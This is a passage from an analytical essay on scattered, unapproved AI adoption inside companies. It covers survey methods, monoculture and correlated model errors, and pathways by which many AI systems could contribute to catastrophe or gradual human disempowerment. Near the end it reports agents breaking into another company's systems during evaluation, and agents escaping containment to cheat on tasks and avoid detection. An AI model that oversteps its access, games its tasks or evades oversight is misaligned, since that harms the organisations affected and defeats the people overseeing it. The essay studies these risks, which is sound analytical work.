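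The hardest part is measuring use on personal devices. Researchers could ask volunteers to install an app that records visits to AI services, but people with something to hide are unlikely to volunteer. A survey technique called randomised response is more promising. Each employee privately rolls a die before answering whether they used an unapproved AI tool for work that month. On a one they answer yes, on a six they answer no, and on anything else they tell the truth. Nobody can infer much from a single answer, but researchers can work out the true share $p$ from the share $y$ who answer yes:

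$$y = \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{2}{3}\,p.$$

If 40% answer yes, about 35% have used an unapproved tool. A second question could cover personal devices in the same way. Network logs would show the visible uses, and the intake office would count the ones it reviewed.

This privacy makes the estimates less precise, so the study would have to be large, and few employers could run it alone. Suppose 30% of staff visibly use unapproved tools at the start. If intake led half of them to hide their use, hidden use would rise by 15 percentage points. If it led three in ten to do so, the rise would be 9 points. With 1,000 respondents in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 6 points, barely enough to tell those outcomes apart. With 4,000 in each, it would be about 3 points, or somewhat more if people at the same site behave alike.

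It would also have to estimate $r$, $u$ and $h$, since the displaced share means little without them. Independent testers could sample uses of each kind and record what data each tool can reach and what it can do with that data. They would need employees to come forward about hidden uses, under a promise of anonymity and no punishment. The company could also run a drill in which it announces a fictional breach at an AI vendor and times how long each site takes to find everyone who uses the vendor's product.

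The order in which employers introduce review and a good assistant may matter most. If review increased hidden use where it came first, but not where staff already had a good assistant, employers should provide the assistant before they require review. If hidden use rose just as much either way, the critics would have a much stronger case against requiring review before use. If it hardly rose at all, the main question about intake would be whether its reviews are good enough to justify the wait.

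## The case for variety over one approved system

A company that wants its staff to stop using unapproved chatbots usually offers an approved one, and the more staff switch to it, the more the company depends on a single product. Defenders of variety think this replaces many small risks with one large one. They can accept that more bad tools get in when teams choose their own, and still argue that when only one team uses a tool, its failure may affect only that team.

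Suppose each of the imagined firm's twelve teams uses a different AI tool, and each tool fails on 1% of days, independently of the others. At least one tool then fails on about 11% of days ($1 - 0.99^{12}$), but all twelve in practice never fail on the same day (the probability is $0.01^{12}$). If the teams share one equally reliable tool, all twelve lose it together on 1% of days. The average is 0.12 team failures a day either way. In a working year of 225 days, the firm can expect about 26 days when some team (nearly always just one) loses its tool if the tools differ, or about two days when every team does if they share one.

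Whether a shared tool or separate tools do more harm depends on how the damage adds up. Teams can often cover for one other team but not for eleven, so a failure that hits all twelve at once may do far more damage than twelve separate failures. If damage grows with the square of the number of teams affected, the shared tool does about eleven times as much damage on average. But if a product needs work from every team before it ships, any single failure delays it, and separate tools delay it on 11% of days instead of 1%. Variety therefore suits teams that work side by side better than teams that work in sequence.

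The CrowdStrike outage is a well-known shared failure from outside AI. On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released an update to its Windows security software that crashed its customers' computers. The Stack reports that most customers' machines updated automatically, and that Microsoft put the number affected at 8.5 million. Hospitals cancelled surgeries, airlines grounded planes and some US emergency call centres had hours-long outages, according to Communications of the ACM. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) says that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July.

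All this came from nearly 1% of Microsoft systems, by the count in Nadeau's *Recent CrowdStrike outage*. The damage was large because so many of those machines were in airlines, banks and hospitals. As with Drift, an intake office would very likely have approved the software. The comparison with AI is limited because a chatbot that stops working usually leaves the computer running. A single product also doesn't have to fail everywhere at once, since an update can go to a few machines first and be halted if they crash.

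### A more accurate system can produce worse decisions

A monoculture can do harm even when no system fails. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

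Suppose two firms hire in turn from three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. In one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, suppose each firm's own evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and a shared algorithm does so 59% of the time. If the first firm uses the algorithm and wrongly hires the middle candidate, the second firm will pick the best remaining candidate 68% of the time using the same ranking. Its own evaluator would do so 76% of the time, despite being less accurate overall, because its errors are independent of the algorithm's.

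On average, the two firms hire candidates worth a total of 2.47 if both use the algorithm and 2.48 if both use their own evaluators. But each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off.

The loss here is under 1%, and the losses in the published examples are also small. In one example with three firms, each firm's average result is 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another, the loss is about 4%. Kleinberg and Raghavan say that monoculture doesn't always do harm, and that the benefit of a much more accurate algorithm would outweigh the effect. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) that in a more general version of the model, firms choosing freely always get at least half of the best achievable total, as long as the rankings are more likely to order any two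 candidates correctly than wrongly.

Inside a company, this result applies when teams pick from a common pool, such as job applicants or suppliers. If twelve teams ask the same assistant to shortlist suppliers, all twelve may overlook the same good one. The result doesn't apply to teams that use the assistant to draft unrelated documents.

Raghavan has since defended monoculture against some of its critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) simulate hiring from 1,000 candidates under three arrangements. A single system that averaged every firm's separate estimates did best, separate estimates came a close second, and an ordinary shared system came last. So the benefit comes from varied information, which one system can in principle pool, though Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether that is practical. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect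 when every outcome follows from a single ranking.

### How often different models make the same mistake

The case for variety is strongest if different tools fail independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one-third expected from random guessing. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more answer options, the rate was 42%, compared with an expected 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Buying the best tools on the market may therefore give less variety than buying a mix of good and mediocre ones.

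Two models may also agree on a wrong answer just because the question is hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same datasets with an allowance for difficulty, and much of the excess agreement disappeared. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models have the same blind spot, this method will classify the questions they get wrong for that reason as hard and hide the monoculture. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, for example, the errors seemed almost unrelated, but adding other companies' models for comparison revealed a connection.

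The reason tools fail together, whether shared training or a difficult contract, matters less to a company than to researchers. If every available tool fails on the same kind of contract, all twelve teams will get that contract wrong.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which doesn't depend on the models. In this test and two similar ones, difficulty explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent votes would achieve.

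Kohli converts the average correlation between models' errors, $\bar\phi$, into the number of independent votes that $k$ models are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}.$$

With $\bar\phi$ = 0.391, nine models are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The imagined firm's twelve tools would count as 2.3, and adding more tools could never raise the figure above 2.6. The comparable figure for human annotators was 5.8. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of the models' errors are closer to differences of opinion. But *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports a similar result for models that answer questions about images, where 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

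An average correlation still doesn't show how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 models failed on 17 problems (5.2%). Calculations from the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%, probably because a few problems are too hard for every model, and adding more models doesn't help with those.

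The form of the question also mattered. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions, there were ten that no model answered correctly. Most office work has no answer options, so the second result is probably the better guide to it, though ten failures are too few to give a precise rate.

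A vendor's name is not a reliable guide to variety either. In a fact-checking experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a model from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose measuring differences directly. They compress two models' responses to the same prompts together, and the combined file is smaller if the responses share a lot of structure. Groups of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. This improvement is useful, but far smaller than it would be if the models' errors were independent.

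Variety can also mean accepting weaker tools. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 90%. If a firm's twelve teams all choose different tools, at most one team has the best one.

All these studies measure wrong answers, and variety probably protects better against other kinds of failure. An outage at one AI company, or a theft of its customers' access keys, needn't affect its competitors. The calculation with twelve independent tools is therefore a reasonable approximation for outages, but much too optimistic for errors of judgement.

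### What unofficial use can teach

Another argument for variety is that nobody knows in advance which tools will help. Suppose one AI tool in ten would be excellent for a firm's work. If the firm picks one at random, it has a 10% chance of finding an excellent tool, but if twelve teams each pick one at random, the chance that at least one team finds one is 72%. Hedden and Raghavan make a related point about hiring, where a single algorithm tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate and so learns little about unfamiliar ones.

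The most quoted evidence that companies learn from unofficial AI use comes from *State of AI in Business 2025*, a report by MIT's Project NANDA. Lichtenberg (2025), describing the report in the Fortune article *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming*, writes that employees at more than 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions. The MIT report says that this unofficial use often gives a better return than formal projects and "reveals what actually works".

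The report drew on more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviews with representatives of 52 organisations and survey responses from 153 senior leaders. None of these is a sample of ordinary employees, so much of the evidence about hidden use seems to come from the people employees were hiding it from. It isn't clear from the article which of the three sources the 90% figure came from. If it came from the 52 organisations, the margin of error would be about 8 points even if they were a random sample, and nothing in the article suggests they were.

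The 90% figure is still plausible, because it counts a company with one regular user the same as a company where everyone uses AI. It also fits the Australian interviews. The claim about returns is much weaker, because a company can't record what a tool costs or earns if it doesn't know about the tool, and employees are more likely to mention the experiments that saved them time than the ones they abandoned.

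The 72% chance is also of little use to the firm if the team that finds the excellent tool tells nobody. Teams at the broadcaster TV 2 chose their tools openly and still failed to learn from one another, and employees who hide their AI use share even less. The argument from learning therefore supports letting teams try different tools openly, with someone comparing the results, but gives little support to hidden use. A tool's popularity would also be a poor test by itself, because staff can see that the tool is convenient but usually can't see what its vendor does with their data.

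### Twelve vendors and one model

Many AI products are built on another company's model, so a firm with twelve vendors may depend on far fewer developers than it thinks. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the software company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. The match doesn't prove that one company was reselling the other's model, but buying both would have given a customer almost no variety.

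Suppose each tool still fails on 1% of days, but half of those failures start in the underlying model and affect every tool built on it.

| Arrangement | Days when some tool fails | Days when at least four teams lose their tool | Days when all twelve do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve tools on twelve models | 11% | Under 0.001% | Practically never |
| Twelve tools on three models | 7% | 1.5% | Practically never |
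| Twelve tools on one model | 6% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| One tool for everyone | 1% | 1% | 1% |

With twelve tools on one model, a total failure happens about once in 200 days. That is half as often as with a single shared tool, but far more often than one would expect from twelve separate contracts. Oversight is also scattered. When all the firm's tools start inventing figures on the same morning, twelve teams complain to twelve vendors, and it may take days for anyone to notice the common cause. An inventory would help only if it recorded the model behind each tool, and preferably the cloud service that runs the model.

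Variety also increases the risk of a leak if all the tools can reach the same data. If each vendor has a 1% chance of a breach each year, and each tool can read the whole customer database, using twelve vendors instead of one raises the yearly chance that someone steals it from 1% to 11%. Using more vendors makes each breach smaller only if each tool can reach just its own team's data.

### Varied tools under common oversight

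These replies don't require everyone to use the same tool. A company can let teams choose different tools while keeping one inventory, one set of permission rules and one channel for reporting incidents. The inventory shows when several tools depend on the same model, the rules keep a breach at one vendor from exposing other teams' data, and the channel warns other teams when one has an incident.

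Most of the protection against a total outage comes from adding a second assistant. If six teams use one assistant and six use another, and the two fail independently, all twelve teams lose their assistant on 0.01% of days, or about once in 44 working years. The average stays at 0.12 team failures a day unless staff can switch to the other assistant when theirs fails, which lowers it to 0.0012. The office has to review two assistants instead of twelve, which its one reviewer might manage.

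Switching to a second model helps only when people notice that the first has failed. An outage is obvious, but a wrong answer can look just like a right one, and the second model may well repeat it. To find two models that rarely share mistakes, a company could test several on its own past tasks with known answers and count how often each pair makes the same ones. The chosen pair probably won't be much more accurate than the better of the two models, since Chen found that combining models rarely beat the best single model on tasks with checkable answers.

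Common oversight can become a shared point of failure. Chen describes companies sending their AI traffic through a routing layer, software that chooses a model for each request and increasingly handles spending and governance too. This makes it easy to replace a failed model, but if every request has to pass through the router, an outage there cuts off every model at once. CrowdStrike's product was also a safeguard that companies had installed. An inventory is safer because staff can keep working while it is offline. A company with a router could let low-risk tools bypass it during an outage and stop only those that can change records or reach sensitive data.

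## Whether scattered adoption could lead to catastrophe

Even the widest failures described so far ended. Nearly all the machines that CrowdStrike's update crashed were working again within ten days, and two companies made Drift's stolen keys useless by cancelling every connection the keys could open. A catastrophe would be harm to a whole society that nobody could undo with repairs like these.

For scattered adoption to cause a catastrophe, several things would probably have to be true at once. AI systems would need the authority to act, and the organisations using them would have to be connected in ways that let problems spread. Records and oversight would have to be too poor for anyone to follow what was happening. Something would have to trigger the failure, and people would have to be unable to stop or recall the systems in time.

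| Condition | What has already happened | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| AI has authority to act | Staff have installed agents such as OpenClaw on work machines | Untracked agents run services that a society depends on |
| Organisations are connected | One supplier's stolen keys opened customer data at many companies | An agent's errors pass through a long series of organisations |
| Records and oversight are lost | A US agency overlooked its own fraud-detection AI for years | Most providers of essential services lose track at the same time |
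| Something triggers a failure | A software update disrupted hospitals and airlines | A trigger hits a society that AI has already weakened |
| Nobody can stop the systems | Nothing comparable, though help has come late | People can't switch the systems off, or can't afford to |

The conditions that have already occurred have rarely occurred in the same place. For example, hidden AI use is common at the Australian infrastructure operators, but nobody interviewed there knew of unapproved AI inside operational systems. The last condition depends partly on timing. In the Drift case, the companies cancelled the connections two days after the attackers had finished copying data.

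The conditions also needn't occur in any particular order. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies systems safety to AI, warns that accidents come from a combination of contributing factors rather than a chain of events. One condition can make another more likely; for example, an organisation that has lost track of its agents will find them harder to stop. Multiplying the probabilities of the five conditions as if they were independent would therefore understate the risk.

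### When a failure spreads and when it dies out

A simple model shows how speed and fragmentation could each turn a local failure into a widespread one. Suppose an organisation in trouble has agents connected to $k$ others, and trouble crosses each connection with probability $b$ a month until the organisation notices and cuts it, after $T$ months. The average number of others it affects is

$$R = k\,\bigl[1-(1-b)^T\bigr].$$

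If $R$ is less than 1, the outbreak dies out after reaching an average of $1/(1-R)$ organisations, including the first. If $R$ is greater than 1, the outbreak may still die out early by chance, but otherwise it grows until it runs short of organisations to affect.

Faster adoption tends to raise $k$, because each new agent adds connections, while scattered adoption tends to raise $T$. The table uses an invented $b$ of 2% and the earlier guesses that a coordinated firm takes three months to discover a problem and a scattered one takes nine.

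| Time to notice | 5 connections | 10 connections | 20 connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 organisations | 2.4 organisations | Can keep growing |
| 9 months | 5.9 organisations | Can keep growing | Can keep growing |

With ten connections each, coordinated firms contain the outbreak, but scattered firms may not. With twenty, even coordinated firms respond too slowly to contain it. A society could therefore cross the threshold at a moderate pace of adoption if its organisations were slow to notice trouble. It could also cross it despite good records if it connected its agents quickly enough.

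Real organisations share many of the same partners, which slows an outbreak. A supplier can also sometimes cut thousands of connections at once. The model also measures only how far trouble spreads. A theft that reaches 700 companies is widespread but not a catastrophe, so severity needs a separate argument.

### Harm with nobody in charge

In the flash crash of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes, a harm that none of the companies intended. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, use the crash to illustrate a category of risk they call "diffusion of responsibility", in which AI harms a society and no company, army or other unified group is primarily accountable for the technology.

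People intervened after the flash crash and reversed the damage. Critch and Russell worry that this may not always be possible, and explain why with a story called "The Production Web". In the story, competing software firms sell assistants that help managers run their companies, and the managers gradually let the assistants take over. Companies that insist on keeping people in charge lose business to cheaper, faster rivals. Eventually, automated firms in construction, utilities, freight and a few other industries supply one another and need nothing from anyone else.

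Auditors learn little because the firms leave few records that a person can read, and even board members can't tell whether the firms still serve people. By the time everyone agrees that they no longer do, people depend on the firms for basic needs. The firms then use up farmland and drinking water, and humanity has to decide when and how to shut them down by force.

The story is fiction, so it can show that such an outcome is coherent but not that it is likely. The outcome in the story depends heavily on fragmentation, because people never manage to agree on when to slow down. It also depends on speed, but mainly on how fast the automated firms operate. An automated firm could outpace its human rivals in every negotiation even if its industry had taken thirty years to adopt AI.

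The fragmentation in this story is between companies. Every firm in the web could have a single intake office and a perfect inventory and still take part. Critch and Russell therefore argue that audits of individual companies won't be enough. They want one or more institutions to monitor how computing systems interact worldwide and assess whether people can still shut them down or redirect them. Company inventories could supply only some of the information those institutions would need.

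*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) explains why reforming a single organisation may change little. Discussions of AI risk usually focus on people misusing a system or on the system malfunctioning. The paper adds a "structural" perspective, which assumes that in many situations the risk would stay much the same if any one actor behaved differently. It compares this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. Its historical example is Europe's railways before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables forced countries to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This may have helped start the war even though the trains worked as intended, though historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

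Their AI example involves haste more than scattered decisions. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car was in a fatal crash, although it had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Those engineers already knew the brake was off, so an inventory would have given them no new information.

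Structural risk can come from speed, fragmentation or both. Competition makes each actor hurry, and the lack of a common authority, especially between countries, stops them from slowing down together. But such a broad idea is hard to test. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post, notes that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. Some structural pressure contributes to almost any accident, so calling a risk structural doesn't show that scattered adoption causes it.

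### Erosion without a single failure

A society might also weaken without any single failure spreading very far. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* describes four stages by which this could happen. A disturbance begins in one system, perhaps as a software bug, and spreads to connected systems. Feedback amplifies it, and beyond some threshold the whole network changes abruptly.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Convincing fakes have ruined public debate, attackers exploit insecure household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets collapse, riots break out, AI systems in hospitals and communication networks fail, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

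According to the hypothesis, a modest disturbance could trigger a catastrophe once a society has become fragile. But the trigger in the scenario is a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so the scenario doesn't show how much the earlier erosion adds. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but much weaker evidence that societies can't recover from one.

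The scenario blames "rapid and unmanaged deployment" for the economic damage, but the hypothesis requires only that damage builds up faster than a society repairs it, which could happen at a moderate pace of deployment. Fragmentation matters because each overseer watches one sector and misses what is building up across sectors. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of sector monitors that share data, with centralised control only for the most advanced AI.

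Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could lead to catastrophe without anything malfunctioning. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people's work. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive, and even a dictator needs security forces that will obey. If AI does the work, these incentives weaken. Companies that keep people in control lose to competitors that don't, and the winners can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion.

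Attempts to fix one part of the problem may put more strain on another. If the state gave everyone an income from the profits of AI, people would have money to spend but would depend on the state, which would no longer depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow the process but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

This argument holds even if every adoption is slow, approved and on an inventory, and every system does exactly what its owner asked. It depends on many separate actors facing the same competitive pressure, with nobody able to hold back on behalf of them all. Central intake inside companies might even speed up the process by making AI safer to adopt. Good records would still help people measure it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and the amount of money it spends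 without supervision, but a company can't report either figure if it doesn't know which AI it uses.

If a catastrophe has no decisive moment, people also have no obvious point at which to intervene. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work would have to happen downstream, by managing how AI enters society and ensuring that people can still meet their needs.

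Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies in these scenarios slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, but Jedlička argues that real people who lose their jobs or privacy tend to organise, and that the conflict could slow or reverse the slide. The objection seems largely right about the scenarios, since neither account explores a case in which resistance works. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that growing economic power in AI companies weakens the politics and culture people would use to resist. Kasirzadeh mentions citizens who resist surveillance, but this only leads to more surveillance. Jedlička still sees danger ahead, and thinks that the mere expectation of very advanced AI could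 cause a social rupture before it arrives.

### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of accidents after the near-disaster at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) describes two properties that make a system dangerous, complexity and tight coupling. Complexity means that the system's parts interact in ways its designers did not expect and its operators cannot follow. Tight coupling means that a failure in one part quickly sets off failures in others. A system with both properties will sometimes collapse after a few small faults, even though everyone involved tries hard to be safe. Perrow calls this a "normal accident" because it follows from the system's design, not because it happens often.

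Scattered adoption adds complexity, since nobody can see how different teams' tools combine, but it could also loosen coupling. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) summarises this trade-off in Perrow's theory: decentralisation loosens coupling but adds complexity, and centralisation does the reverse. Perrow favours networks of separate modules, because a failure in one is less likely to bring down the rest. On that view, a firm with twelve separate tools might be safer than a firm with one.

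But separately chosen tools work as modules only if something keeps them apart. If all twelve can read the same customer database, or have a hidden dependence on the same underlying model, the firm gets the complexity of a scattered system with the coupling of a central one. That combination is the best case for applying Perrow's theory to fragmented adoption. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that anyone applying the theory to a particular AI deployment has to show which interactions would cause trouble. It also notes that divided responsibility can provide effective checks when people have clear roles and the power to intervene.

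Perrow's argument depends on how people arrange a system, so it doesn't require rapid deployment. Speed matters more in a version that *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) attributes to Maas, in which AI systems are prone to normal accidents because they are complex and opaque, they interact quickly, and their designers have competing goals and are racing one another. The suggested remedies include keeping AI out of some important functions and limiting its autonomy or interaction speed.

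Some of Perrow's examples count against blaming fragmentation. He doesn't classify Chernobyl or Fukushima as normal accidents, because the people in charge did not act safely. Fukushima's operator eventually admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Government agencies, some large investors and risk assessors inside financial firms gave warnings before the 2008 financial crisis, but the profits were too attractive. In these cases somebody saw the danger, so better records alone would not have prevented the disaster.

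Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that safeguards can also cause accidents by adding complexity. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. An automatic control that disconnects suspicious agents across an industry could likewise turn a false alarm into an outage.

### Why today's scattered AI may be too weak

Most hidden AI use that researchers have documented consists of people asking chatbots for text, and the known harm is limited. A chatbot's mistake can have further effects only if the person who reads it doesn't catch it. Many steps would separate an employee's badly summarised report from the collapse of a society, and no study has observed them.

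AI agents shorten that distance because they can act without a person checking each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that agent releases accelerated sharply during 2025 and that agents became more autonomous. It also observes that most frameworks for managing the risks of general-purpose AI give agents limited attention. OpenClaw's spread in early 2026 showed that agents can reach work machines within weeks. The mild harm seen from chatbots is therefore weak evidence of what unapproved agents might do.

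Wider use isn't evidence of catastrophe either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, explains that errors can pass from one agent to another and that agents built on the same model may fail together, but it found that evidence of such failures in deployed systems "remains limited". Teams of agents have failed in these ways in laboratories, but the claim that connected organisations could fail similarly still rests mostly on inference.

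A harder objection is that the most dangerous capabilities belong to a few developers. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. An independent scientific panel reviewed the incident, and the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises its findings. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it were all present in a real system. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he also described agents from leading companies that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection.

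The breach at Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI was testing, not from an unapproved office tool. OpenAI could still have tested those agents even if every company had required central intake for the AI its staff used. Anyone worried mainly about catastrophe therefore has good reason to start with AI developers.

Scattered adoption could still make such an incident worse, even if it doesn't cause an agent to misbehave. The agents crossed from one organisation into another, and the panel warns that a local failure could spread across organisational and national borders. It also concludes that the immediate lesson is about neglected cybersecurity basics. A misbehaving agent can go further if it finds forgotten access keys and overly broad permissions, and organisations that don't track their AI tools probably have more of both.

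People stopped the agents, and the UN panel does not predict a severe loss of control. But the panel does not take this success as assurance about more capable systems. Its preliminary report found "no scientific guarantees" that agents will not violate instructions, according to the news outlet Rudaw.

Many scattered systems may also be much less dangerous than one powerful system. A thousand office agents serving different people would often get in each other's way, whereas a single capable system could pursue one plan and conceal it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three requirements for a loss of control: AI must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. Scattered adoption mainly affects opportunity. The report judged in February that AI systems did not yet have the necessary abilities.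 It also records deep disagreement among experts, some of whom consider such scenarios implausible while others think human extinction is possible.

Harm doesn't always require a plan or great ability. The trading algorithms that together caused the 2010 flash crash did not conspire and were far less capable than current agents. But weak systems are also easier to stop, which is one reason the crash did not become a catastrophe.

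Having only a few developers may also make the systems easier to stop. If thousands of companies' agents run on a model that one developer hosts, the developer can cut them all off at once, even if the companies don't know how many agents they have. Nobody can do that for a model people have downloaded to their own machines. Cutting off a hosted model would still be a difficult decision once hospitals and power companies relied on it, because the developer would have to weigh the harm the agents were doing against an outage that might be worse than CrowdStrike's.
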